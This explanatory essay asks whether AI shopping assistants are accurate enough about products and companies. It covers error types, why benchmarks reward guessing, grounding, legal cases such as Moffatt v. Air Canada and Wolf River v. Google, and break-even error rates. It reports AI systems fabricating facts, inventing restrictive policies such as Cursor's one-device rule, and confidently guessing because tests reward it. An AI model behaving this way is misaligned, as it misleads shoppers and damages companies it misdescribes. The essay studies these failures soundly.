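# Whether AI assistants are accurate enough about products and companies for commercial use

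## How assistants come to state false facts about products and companies

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which is a statistical model of text. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text to continue a passage word by word, then train it further to give useful answers. Shoppers ask these systems what a product costs, what it does and whether the company honours its refunds. A shopping assistant only answers questions, while a shopping agent can also search stores, fill a cart or pay.

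AI assistants' answers read well, but some are false. Researchers call this hallucination, which here means a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. The term covers both a price that expired yesterday and a refund policy that never existed. A merchant who wants fewer errors needs to know which kind the assistant makes, because fresher price data will correct the expired price but not the invented refund policy.

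The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) made an early distinction between closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations. In a closed-domain hallucination, the user tells the model to use only a given text, and the model adds information that the text does not contain. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to a particular text. If someone pastes in a vacuum cleaner's product page and asks for a summary, a five-year warranty that appears nowhere on the page is a closed-domain error. If the assistant invents the same warranty when asked about the vacuum without the page, the error is open-domain. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points above GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points above it at avoiding closed-domain ones. Those figures are now dated, and the distinction has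 blurred because a current assistant may fetch a page and then fill the gaps from memory, without the shopper being able to tell which information came from the page.

### From question to answer

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant how much a vacuum cleaner costs and whether it has a HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filter, a grade of filter that traps fine dust. The maker sells a standard edition without the filter for $249 and a pet edition with it for $329. Each edition has its own stock keeping unit (SKU), the code for one exact version of a product.

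An assistant may state false facts when a shopper asks about "this" product and the assistant can't tell which product that is. An assistant on the shop's own page can get the SKU from the page. A general assistant may have only a photograph, or a product name shared by two editions, and should then ask which one the shopper means. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that didn't specify what they referred to. The models either asked for clarification or answered, and the answers were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the missing context or the assumption behind the answer.

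An assistant that does not look anything up answers from its training. Its language model holds no price list. Training has adjusted the model's weights so that some continuations of a text are more probable than others. If many articles gave a product's launch price as $299, the model is likely to give that price even if it has since changed. The model can also attribute a common feature to a product that lacks it. If most vacuums in a class have HEPA filters, the model is likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a particular vacuum in that class has one, even if it doesn't.

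An assistant decides whether to search, and the shopper rarely sees that decision. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its likely complexity and its need for tools. Two shoppers who ask nearly the same question could therefore get answers from different models. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model without a reliable signal of its own uncertainty will search when it doesn't need to or fail to search when it should.

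When an assistant looks up a product, it mainly uses web search or a product feed. A web search returns whatever pages rank well, which may include the maker's page, a reseller's page or a two-year-old review, and some shop pages have no price that software can read. A product feed is a structured file in which a seller supplies prices, stock and specifications to a platform, typically with a separate record for each SKU. A feed makes it much clearer which number is the price, but it is only as current as the last upload. If a shop raises a price at nine in the morning and sends its file at midnight, answers based on the feed will be wrong until then because of the shop's delay, even if the model copies the record perfectly.

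The model can also misread a page it has retrieved. The page for the vacuum might show a crossed-out list price, a sale price, a monthly instalment and a members' price, above a comparison table with a tick for HEPA in the pet edition's column. The model could give the wrong price or attribute the HEPA filter to another edition, even though the correct information is on the page. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes the general point that even with perfect retrieval, a model can misinterpret the retrieved facts, or fail to resolve conflicts between them or with what it retains from training.

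A model can add errors as it writes. *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Amazon on models that fill the empty fields of product listings. In one example, the model supplied a brand, "Lilly Pulitzer", which the source listing supported, and a size, "12inchx10inch", which the team's checks marked as hallucinated. Both values look equally reliable in the finished listing. A model can similarly turn the "HEPA filter" listed on a vacuum's page into a "washable HEPA filter".

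An assistant's tone gives shoppers little help in catching these errors. On the questions in *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

### The kinds of error

Five kinds of error come out of these steps. The table keeps to the vacuum and its maker.

| Kind of error | What has gone wrong | Example |
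|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | No source contains the claim | The assistant promises a 90-day refund on opened vacuums, and the retailer has no such policy |
| Stale | The claim was true once and no longer is | The assistant quotes $199, a sale price that ended on Sunday |
| Wrong entity | The claim belongs to another firm or product with the same name | Asked whether the maker is solvent, the assistant reports the bankruptcy of a cleaning contractor that shares its name |
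| Wrong variant | The claim belongs to another SKU or billing plan of the same product | The assistant gives the standard edition the pet edition's HEPA filter |
| Unsupported | The checker finds no evidence either way, and the claim may be true | The assistant calls the vacuum quiet enough for a small flat, and no source gives a noise level |

To tell whether an answer is correct, and what kind of error it contains if not, a checker needs a verified record of what was true, for which SKU and at what time. Researchers call this record the ground truth. For example, "$249" is correct for the standard edition of a product, but for the pet edition it is a wrong-variant error, or a stale one if that edition cost $249 last month. The problem is worse with subscriptions. A software firm may charge $10 a month to customers who pay for a year and $14 to those who pay monthly, which makes "$10 a month"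 both true and misleading.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Jiang and colleagues counted anything that contradicts the source listing or lacks support in it as a hallucination, and left for later work whether unsupported values were true. This is reasonable for a tool that rewrites listings, since the listing is the reference. But a shopping assistant may draw a true fact from another source, and counting that fact as a hallucination will overstate the error rate. The Amazon team's detector met its targets on structured fields, such as material or size, but raised too many false alarms on free text, largely because common-sense inference and invention look alike there. For example, if a page mentions only strong suction and a brush roll, it is unclear whether "good for pet hair" is a fabrication.

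### Why product facts are harder than encyclopedia facts

Language models seldom get the capital of France wrong, but they do worse on obscure facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best available account of why. Any language model can also be used as a classifier. It assigns a probability to every sentence it might produce, so one can label sentences above a chosen threshold "valid" and those below it "error". If those labels are often wrong because nothing in the training data separates the true sentences from the false ones, then the model must also produce false sentences. With some correction terms, the rate at which it generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it misclassifies sentences.

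Spelling follows patterns, and a model can learn them. Birthdays do not. For arbitrary facts of this sort Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound, which holds with at least 99% probability for a model fresh from its first stage of training:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once in the data, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. With a lot of data and a well-calibrated model, the last two terms are small. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The intuition comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once as a good estimate of how much has not been seen at all.

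The theorem concerns facts such as birthdays, and extending it to products and companies is an inference, though a natural one. Thousands of pages describe a bestselling vacuum, as they do a national capital, but the dustbag capacity of a small maker's third model may appear only once, like a birthday in a single obituary. Similarly, a listed company has annual reports and press coverage, while a regional dealer may have only one page of its own. The size of the term 2/E depends on the question. A price has hundreds of plausible wrong values, so E is large and the term barely weakens the bound. "Does it have a HEPA filter?" has one wrong answer, which makes the bound useless, and a model that guesses blindly will be right about half the time. Invented prices should therefore be wrong far more often than invented yes-or-no features, and a model's score on a test that mixes the two will depend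 on the proportion of each.

*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, cites a study in which ChatGPT hallucinated only 0.6% of its academic references when asked about science with a broad, established consensus. The article calls this evidence episodic. Very little of the information in a product catalogue has that kind of consensus behind it.

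Product facts pose two further difficulties that birthdays don't. Unlike a birthday, a price can change every day, so even a model that perfectly remembered every page in its training data would still quote old prices. Product variants are also easy to confuse, since the standard and pet editions share most of their name, their photographs and nearly all of their description. A language model is useful largely because it applies what holds in one context to similar contexts, but with two nearly identical products, this leads it to say that the filter included with one edition comes with the other.

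### Why models guess

None of this explains why an assistant that lacks a fact doesn't admit it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that three popular assistants, asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, gave three different wrong answers. One was a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which the assistant said was listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

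One explanation is that developers train and select models using tests that award points for correct answers but deduct none for wrong ones. Suppose a model faces 100 questions about vacuum prices, and its best guess on each has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses every time, on average it scores 30 points and tells 70 people a false price. If it always answers "I don't know", it scores zero and misleads nobody. A developer who compares models by their share of correct answers will pick the one that guesses. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, that model would average 30 − 70 = −40 points and rank below the one that answers "I don't know".

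If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Most prominent tests don't penalise errors, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

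Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that gives more false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. O4-mini was more accurate but gave nearly four times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026, having each model generate two answers and abstain if they disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with one point deducted per error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score rose for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

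*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests state their penalties in the question, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Three of the paper's four authors wrote it at OpenAI, and it puts much of the blame on the field's shared tests. Developers also tune models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Wei Xing, an assistant professor writing for The Conversation, adds that users want a confident answer to any question and that checking a model's certainty takes computing time, so the business incentives would remain even if the tests changed. That seems right for a free consumer chatbot, but a retailer that has to refund customers after a wrong answer has a reason to prevent such answers.

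*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more radical objection, arguing that no scoring rule can help much because a language model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for a claim. On this view, "I don't know" is another learned pattern of words, which the model produces when the context resembles those that called for it in training. Kalai and colleagues had already answered the related claim that hallucination is inevitable. They pointed out that a system never hallucinates if it consists of a question-and-answer database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is a somewhat weak reply about conversational models, since nobody would want to talk to such a system, but it fairly well describes a shopping assistant that reads prices from a feed and refuses to supply them from anywhere else.

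The claim that models have no such mechanism is also too strong. In the *Nature* experiment the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, and disagreement between two answers did identify errors. Yona and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, make the better objection that this signal is weak. They found that published scores for how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a simulation at 0.71, a model that starts with 25% errors can reach 5% only by withholding 52% of its correct answers, or about 39 of the 75 it would have got right out of 100 questions. At 0.85 it still loses about 28%. The *Nature* results are consistent with this. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so a model that refused every question would have beaten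 them.

So better incentives would help, but by less than the exam analogy suggests. It is still unclear how much of the problem comes from missing knowledge and how much from rewarding bluffing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them in an experiment. Yona and colleagues propose that models express their doubt instead of declining to answer, so that correct answers aren't withheld. A reply like "probably around $250, but check" is useful to someone who is browsing, but an agent about to pay would still have to look up the price.

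### What grounding can repair

Looking up the price is an example of grounding, developers' term for basing an answer on retrieved text or records instead of on what the model learned in training. The most common technique is retrieval-augmented generation. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes it as connecting the model to trusted data so that the model retrieves relevant information before it writes. The small maker's dustbag no longer has to be in the training data, and the price can be today's. Grounding also leaves a record, so a checker can compare the answer with the page it came from. In the GPT-4 report's terms, grounding turns an open-domain problem into something close to a closed-domain one.

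Grounding does not correct errors in the source, so if the feed has the wrong price, a grounded assistant will repeat it. Jiang and colleagues used the seller's data as the definitive reference, on the stated assumption that it describes the product accurately, but noted that data from third-party sellers is often noisy and badly formatted. Their subject suggests a further risk. Retailers now use language models to fill in missing listing fields, and a size or material invented by one model can become the source that another cites faithfully. Checking the answer against the page would not catch the error.

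Grounding also doesn't ensure that the model uses a page about the right company or product. The top result for a firm with a common name may be about its namesake, and a search for a product's standard edition may rank the pet edition's page higher. When two pages disagree, the model has to weigh them against each other and against what it learned in training. Yona and colleagues warn that a low error rate in a grounded system may reflect good retrieval and conceal how the model behaves when retrieval fails.

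The hardest case is a question that no available page answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but point out that a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing when the search yields no confident answer. Developers can add a filter to catch false answers. Amazon Web Services, which sells one, told customers that it catches over 75% of hallucinated responses. By that figure, up to a quarter would still reach the shopper. Some pages will never exist, because many business software firms publish no prices and ask buyers to request a quote. The correct answer to a question about price is then that the vendor doesn't publish one, and an assistant can give that answer only if its developers have rewarded answers like it.

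## What false claims cost, and who pays

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a shopper with a dust allergy that the standard edition of the vacuum cleaner from the previous section has a HEPA filter, and she buys it. She must then pay to return it or put up with it. If the assistant belonged to the shop, the shop may owe her a refund and may lose her as a customer. A rival maker that honestly states on its page that its own basic model lacks the filter has lost a sale, and will probably never find out why. If the assistant had instead falsely told her that the vacuum's maker was bankrupt, that maker would have lost the sale, even though it had no part in the conversation.

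The company that developed the assistant is missing from this list. A false answer about a vacuum costs OpenAI or Google money only if users notice the error and trust the assistant less, or if a court or regulator makes the company pay. Both sometimes happen. The company best able to prevent an error may therefore lose little from it.

### What a wrong answer does to trust

The best evidence on how shoppers react comes from an experiment by Sayyed Khawar Abbas, Hafiz Muhammad Junaid and Aseel Smerat, published in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research* in August 2026. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiment's design and results.

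The researchers interviewed 25 consumers in 15 European countries who said they had come across incorrect AI output while shopping online. They used the interviews to develop a survey experiment with 590 English-speaking consumers from the same countries. Each participant read a short scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with hallucinated information. Some also saw a transparency cue, which gave them information about the system. Participants rated how badly the assistant had violated their expectations. The average rating was 4.48 after a hallucinated recommendation and 2.18 after an accurate one, a large effect.

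In the study's statistical model, participants who felt more let down by a wrong answer became more sceptical and more inclined to check. They also thought less of the assistant's competence and adjusted their trust in it more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to keep using the assistant or to buy the product, and more likely to speak badly of it to others. Once the model included the adjustment of trust, the wrong answer had no statistically significant direct effect on these three intentions. If the model is right, a shopper who runs into one error but still thinks the assistant is dependable may well go on to buy.

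That account is plausible, but the experiment supports its first step better than the later ones. The researchers controlled which recommendation each participant read but not how much trust each participant lost, and they measured both trust and intentions by asking. Someone who disliked the scenario might have given low ratings on everything. A path can also be nonzero without reaching statistical significance.

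False claims can also damage the brand. *Is Hallucination Not a Flaw?* (Zhao, 2026) reports an advertising experiment with 398 participants in which factual hallucinations worsened attitudes to the brand, while what Zhao calls creative hallucinations improved them. The second finding could reassure a retailer that commissions a fanciful advertisement, but not one whose assistant describes a filter that doesn't exist.

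Abbas and his colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell people more about the system. A cue with this information, shown to randomly assigned participants, did not significantly reduce the effect of a wrong answer on their expectations. Participants who perceived the assistant as more transparent did react differently to its errors, but they rated its transparency after reading the scenario, and people who are inclined to forgive an assistant may also be inclined to call it transparent. Interviewees had little use for apologies or broad explanations and wanted the seller to fix the cause. The researchers recommend grounding, disclosure of uncertainty and access to human help, but they did not compare these remedies in a controlled test.

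None of this gives a figure for lost sales. The participants chose to take part, came from online channels and were spread unevenly across the 15 countries. They also described what they would do in an imagined purchase. To find out how much each false answer costs and decide how many it can permit, a retailer would have to measure returns and repeat purchases in its own shop.

The result is also hard to apply because shoppers can feel let down only by errors they notice. A shopper who finds at the checkout that the price is wrong stops trusting the assistant, but one who never learns that her vacuum lacks the HEPA filter the assistant described goes on trusting it and bears the whole loss herself. Invented features and wrong variants are harder to notice than wrong prices, so the risk of losing trust gives developers less reason to prevent them.

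### When the seller's own assistant is wrong

The best-known legal case about a false answer to a customer began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

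Moffatt booked a flight out for C$794.98 and a flight back for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative pointed to the link but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, and won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) gives the tribunal's reasons.

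Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because in effect it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot.

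The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement price, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. (The fares and taxes itemised in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Two slips of $10 in the addition cost Moffatt $20.)

The Air Canada ruling is narrower than people suggest when they cite it as settling that a company must honour whatever its AI promises. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on terms in its tariff without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether well-drafted terms could have protected it. The airline also did not explain how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may well have been an older, scripted system, and the false rule may have been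 an outdated one that a person had entered.

The test that Rivers applied matters more for a retailer. Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, but it did not have to guarantee that they were. A company that tests its assistant, records the results and corrects the errors it finds could argue that it took such care, which Air Canada did not argue. Its position would be weak if its own tests had found the error and it had left the assistant running.

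The assistant in Moffatt's case offered more than the company's policy allowed. An assistant can also invent a restriction, which directly loses the seller customers. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that a new security policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. Programmers often work on several machines, and after the user posted the reply on Reddit, others there said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, publicly denied the policy existed, apologised, and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

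The damage to Cursor came within hours, without a court ruling. The incident also shows why an invented policy can do more harm than a wrong specification. Customers can check a specification against the product, but they have no better source on a company's policy than the company itself. The logouts made Cursor's invented one-device rule more convincing, because such a rule would have caused them.

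### When someone else's assistant describes a company

Air Canada and Cursor could correct their own systems, but a company has far less control over claims about it in search results or a general assistant's answers.

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 its employees found a false statement about the company in a Google AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and places above its search results. According to the company's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the overview stated that the Minnesota Attorney General was suing Wolf River Electric over hidden fees, high-pressure selling and misleading claims about savings.

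The overview cited four sources: a Minnesota Star Tribune article about homeowners hit by hidden solar fees, a customer review, a publication by the attorney general and a KROC News report. Wolf River alleges that none of them reports a lawsuit against it. The attorney general's publication lists ten parties to a lawsuit and the KROC report names four solar sales companies, but neither list includes Wolf River. This looks like a wrong-entity error, in the earlier table's terms, in which a real lawsuit against other solar companies was reported as one against Wolf River.

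Other searches produced different versions. One overview dated the lawsuit to 2022 and described it as ongoing, while another dated it to March 2024. A third listed Wolf River, which makes no loans, among "solar lending companies" that the attorney general had sued, and mentioned consent judgments that returned over $300,000 to consumers. A fourth suggested that readers who felt misled by Wolf River consider filing a complaint with the attorney general. Even people who had never heard of a lawsuit could come across these overviews, because Google's autocomplete offered "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to anyone who began typing the company's name.

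PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers told them they had backed out after searching on Google. The company sued in March 2025. It alleges that one customer cited the supposed lawsuit against the company, heard from the chief executive that it was false, and still ended a $150,000 contract. The total losses are much less certain, and the figures for them come from the plaintiff. A letter served with the complaint put the damage in 2024 at $24.7 million, and less than three months later the company estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Even an impartial expert would struggle to work out the true number, because some customers would have cancelled anyway and others may have read the overview and never called.

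As of the latest reported ruling, from January 2026, no court had decided whether Google defamed the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the order. Google had moved the case from state to federal court, which it had to do within 30 days of being able to tell that more than $75,000 was at stake. Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that Google could tell this on 14 March 2025 from a letter claiming $24.7 million, but did not act until 9 June. He therefore sent the case back to the Minnesota court.

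The Volokh Conspiracy considers Wolf River Electric's claim considerably stronger than some earlier ones against AI companies, because the company does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. In American law, a public figure must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which is hard to show about a sentence that no person wrote. A private company usually has to prove only negligence. It is also unclear whether Google can rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what others publish through them. Wolf River argues that it cannot, because Google created the statements itself and they appear nowhere else.

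A German court has already accepted a similar argument. On 28 May 2026 the regional court Landgericht München I held Google directly liable for an AI overview, after a complaint from the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. The overview appeared when people searched for the companies together with the word "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. It began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* explains that the court found the overview had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. Breaches of the court's injunction carry fines of up to €250,000 each, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

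Google argued that users could check the links themselves and knew not to blindly trust AI-generated information. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected both points because the overview was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Rivers reasoned similarly about Air Canada's link. The ruling is not final, and Google has said it will appeal. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes it as a preliminary ruling with a temporary injunction. An injunction stops the false statement but does not compensate the publishers for customers they have already lost.

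American courts have not agreed on how to treat warnings that AI output may be wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. More recent claims have survived their first challenge. In July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss an activist's claim against Google over false allegations of crimes (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). But the judge had to decide only whether the claim could possibly succeed, and Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. In September, a federal judge in Illinois let part of another person's case against Google proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

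These cases suggest that complaining to the developer is a slow remedy. The German publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first*, which draws on the court record. Robby Starbuck, the activist in the Delaware case, alleges that he first alerted Google in December 2023 and that its systems were still producing false statements about him in October 2025. A newspaper can correct an article once, but because an assistant generates a new answer for each query, a company that has one false sentence removed may find the same claim reworded the next day. The company has to keep asking the question in several forms to check whether the claim has returned.

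### The rival that told the truth

Competitors of a wrongly praised company have the most trouble proving harm. Wolf River could point to a false sentence that named it and to a customer who cited that sentence. A vacuum maker that loses a sale because an assistant falsely said a rival's product had a certain filter has no such evidence. Its sales are slightly lower than they would have been, which many things could explain. The praised company has little reason to report the error.

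In his 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars, the economist George Akerlof described how buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones will not pay extra for the good ones, so honest sellers gradually withdraw. An assistant that compared products accurately would reduce this problem, but one that credited every vacuum in a class with the features of the best would make it worse, because a maker that pays for a HEPA filter could no longer charge extra for it. It is still unknown how often assistants' errors change which company makes the sale. The trust experiment does not address this, since its questions covered only the assistant and the product it recommended.

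Competition law helps a business harmed by false praise of a competitor only if the competitor made the claim. In the United States, the Lanham Act allows a business to sue a competitor over false statements in the competitor's advertising, which could include statements by an assistant on the competitor's own website. If a general assistant invents the claim unprompted, the competitor has not advertised anything, and it is unclear whom the harmed business could sue.

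### The duties in force in December 2026

Laws against misleading consumers, which predate AI assistants, are the main ones that apply when a seller's own assistant is wrong. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from giving false information about matters such as a product's main characteristics, its price or the buyer's rights, if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The prohibition applies even if the trader did not intend to deceive anyone.

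The error does not have to be widespread either. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Hungarian cable company UPC had given one subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading practice, even though the company had erred by accident and the customer could have found the right date himself. A retailer therefore cannot rely on a low average error rate as a complete defence, although regulators with limited staff will pursue patterns before single mistakes.

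In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar rule against deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Shoppers cannot sue under that act themselves and have to use state consumer laws or contract and negligence claims. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

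These rules apply more clearly to a shop's own assistant than to a general one. The European directive covers practices directly connected with promoting or selling products to consumers. A retailer whose assistant misstates a price is clearly covered, but a developer whose chatbot misstates the price of another company's vacuum may not be, at least while the developer earns nothing from the sale. Developers will find it harder to argue that they fall outside the directive as their assistants take commissions and process payments. The directive protects only consumers, so a small business that signs up for software after an assistant wrongly quotes $10 a month has to rely on contract law or rules on misrepresentation.

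European shoppers have a simpler remedy for many ordinary mistakes, because they can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, although they often have to pay the postage. The shopper with the wrong vacuum would recover most of her money if she noticed in time. The right does not cover made-to-order goods or a flight like Moffatt's.

As Nordqvist notes, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The requirement does not cover the accuracy of the answers. Disclosure would not have helped Moffatt, who evidently knew that the chatbot was not an employee. It might have helped Cursor's customers a little, since some of them thought Sam was a person and might otherwise have doubted the policy sooner.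 The randomised cue in the trust experiment gives little reason to expect a larger effect from a label.

The other new European law is the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can in some circumstances presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It therefore does not provide the missing remedy against developers for purely financial losses, such as an inflated fare, an unnecessary subscription or a cancelled solar contract. It also excludes damage to property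 used only for professional purposes.

Even when someone is hurt, it is unclear whether the directive covers an assistant's false answer. Its recitals state that information is not a product. Under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that printing bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The advice told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that an assistant's false answer is also information. An injured user could reply that the product is the software, which is defective if it invents safety information. No court has had the chance to decide this under the new rules. If the shopper with the dust allergy became ill because her vacuum had no HEPA filter, she would have to win that argument before the directive could help her. The directive would not apply if she had bought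 the wrong vacuum but had not been harmed by it.

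## Setting an acceptable error rate for each use

An assistant that gets one product fact in fifty wrong may be accurate enough to suggest vacuum cleaners but far too unreliable to buy them. If it suggests a discontinued model, the shopper finds out on the next page and loses a minute. If it orders the standard edition for someone who needs the HEPA filter, she has to return it. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how the assistant is used.

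Uses differ in how much checking happens before a false claim causes a loss. A shopper who asks for ideas still has to open a product page and choose. One who asks whether a particular vacuum has a HEPA filter may check the page or may trust the assistant's answer. When a shop's own assistant states a price or a refund policy, shoppers have less reason to check, because the shop sets both. When an agent buys without review, nobody checks anything until the parcel arrives. McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* divides this range more finely, into six levels of delegation, and adds that the levels describe what agents can do rather than what consumers will allow.

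### The break-even error rate

Suppose each correct claim is worth g to the seller, perhaps because it saves a call to customer support or helps to close a sale. A false claim earns nothing. With probability h the shopper acts on it, and this causes a loss of c. If a share p of all claims is false, the average claim is worth

(1 − p) × g − p × h × c

This is zero when g = p × (g + h × c), so the break-even claim error rate is

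p* = g / (g + h × c)

In an invented example, a correct claim is worth $0.05, shoppers act on 5% of false claims, and each false claim they act on costs $40 in postage, handling and lost goods. The expected loss from a false claim is 5% of $40, or $2, so p* is 0.05/2.05, or about 2.4%. If shoppers act on every false claim, the expected loss rises to $40 and p* falls to about 0.12%. The table uses the same gain and loss for all four uses and changes only h, whose values are also invented.

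| Use | False claims acted on (h) | Break-even claim error rate (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | 1% | 11% |
| Answering product questions | 5% | 2.4% |
| Stating prices and policies in the seller's name | 50% | 0.25% |
| Buying without review | 100% | 0.12% |

The formula is equivalent to the exam rule from *Why models guess*, with the penalty L equal to (h × c) / g. In the product-question row, L is 40, so the assistant should answer only when it is at least 97.6% likely to be right.

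At the break-even error rate, p*, the assistant earns the seller nothing, so the acceptable rate should be set below p*. At half of p*, the average claim in the product-question row is worth about 2.5 cents, half of what it would be worth if the assistant made no errors.

An assistant's overall error rate can also be within the limit while some of its answers lose money. Suppose 90% of questions concern popular vacuums, on which the assistant is wrong 0.2% of the time, and 10% concern obscure ones, on which it is wrong 10% of the time. The overall error rate is about 1.2%, well under the limit, but each answer about an obscure vacuum loses 15.5 cents on average. If the assistant declined those questions, its average value per question would rise from 2.6 to 4.1 cents. A seller should therefore set and check a limit for each kind of claim.

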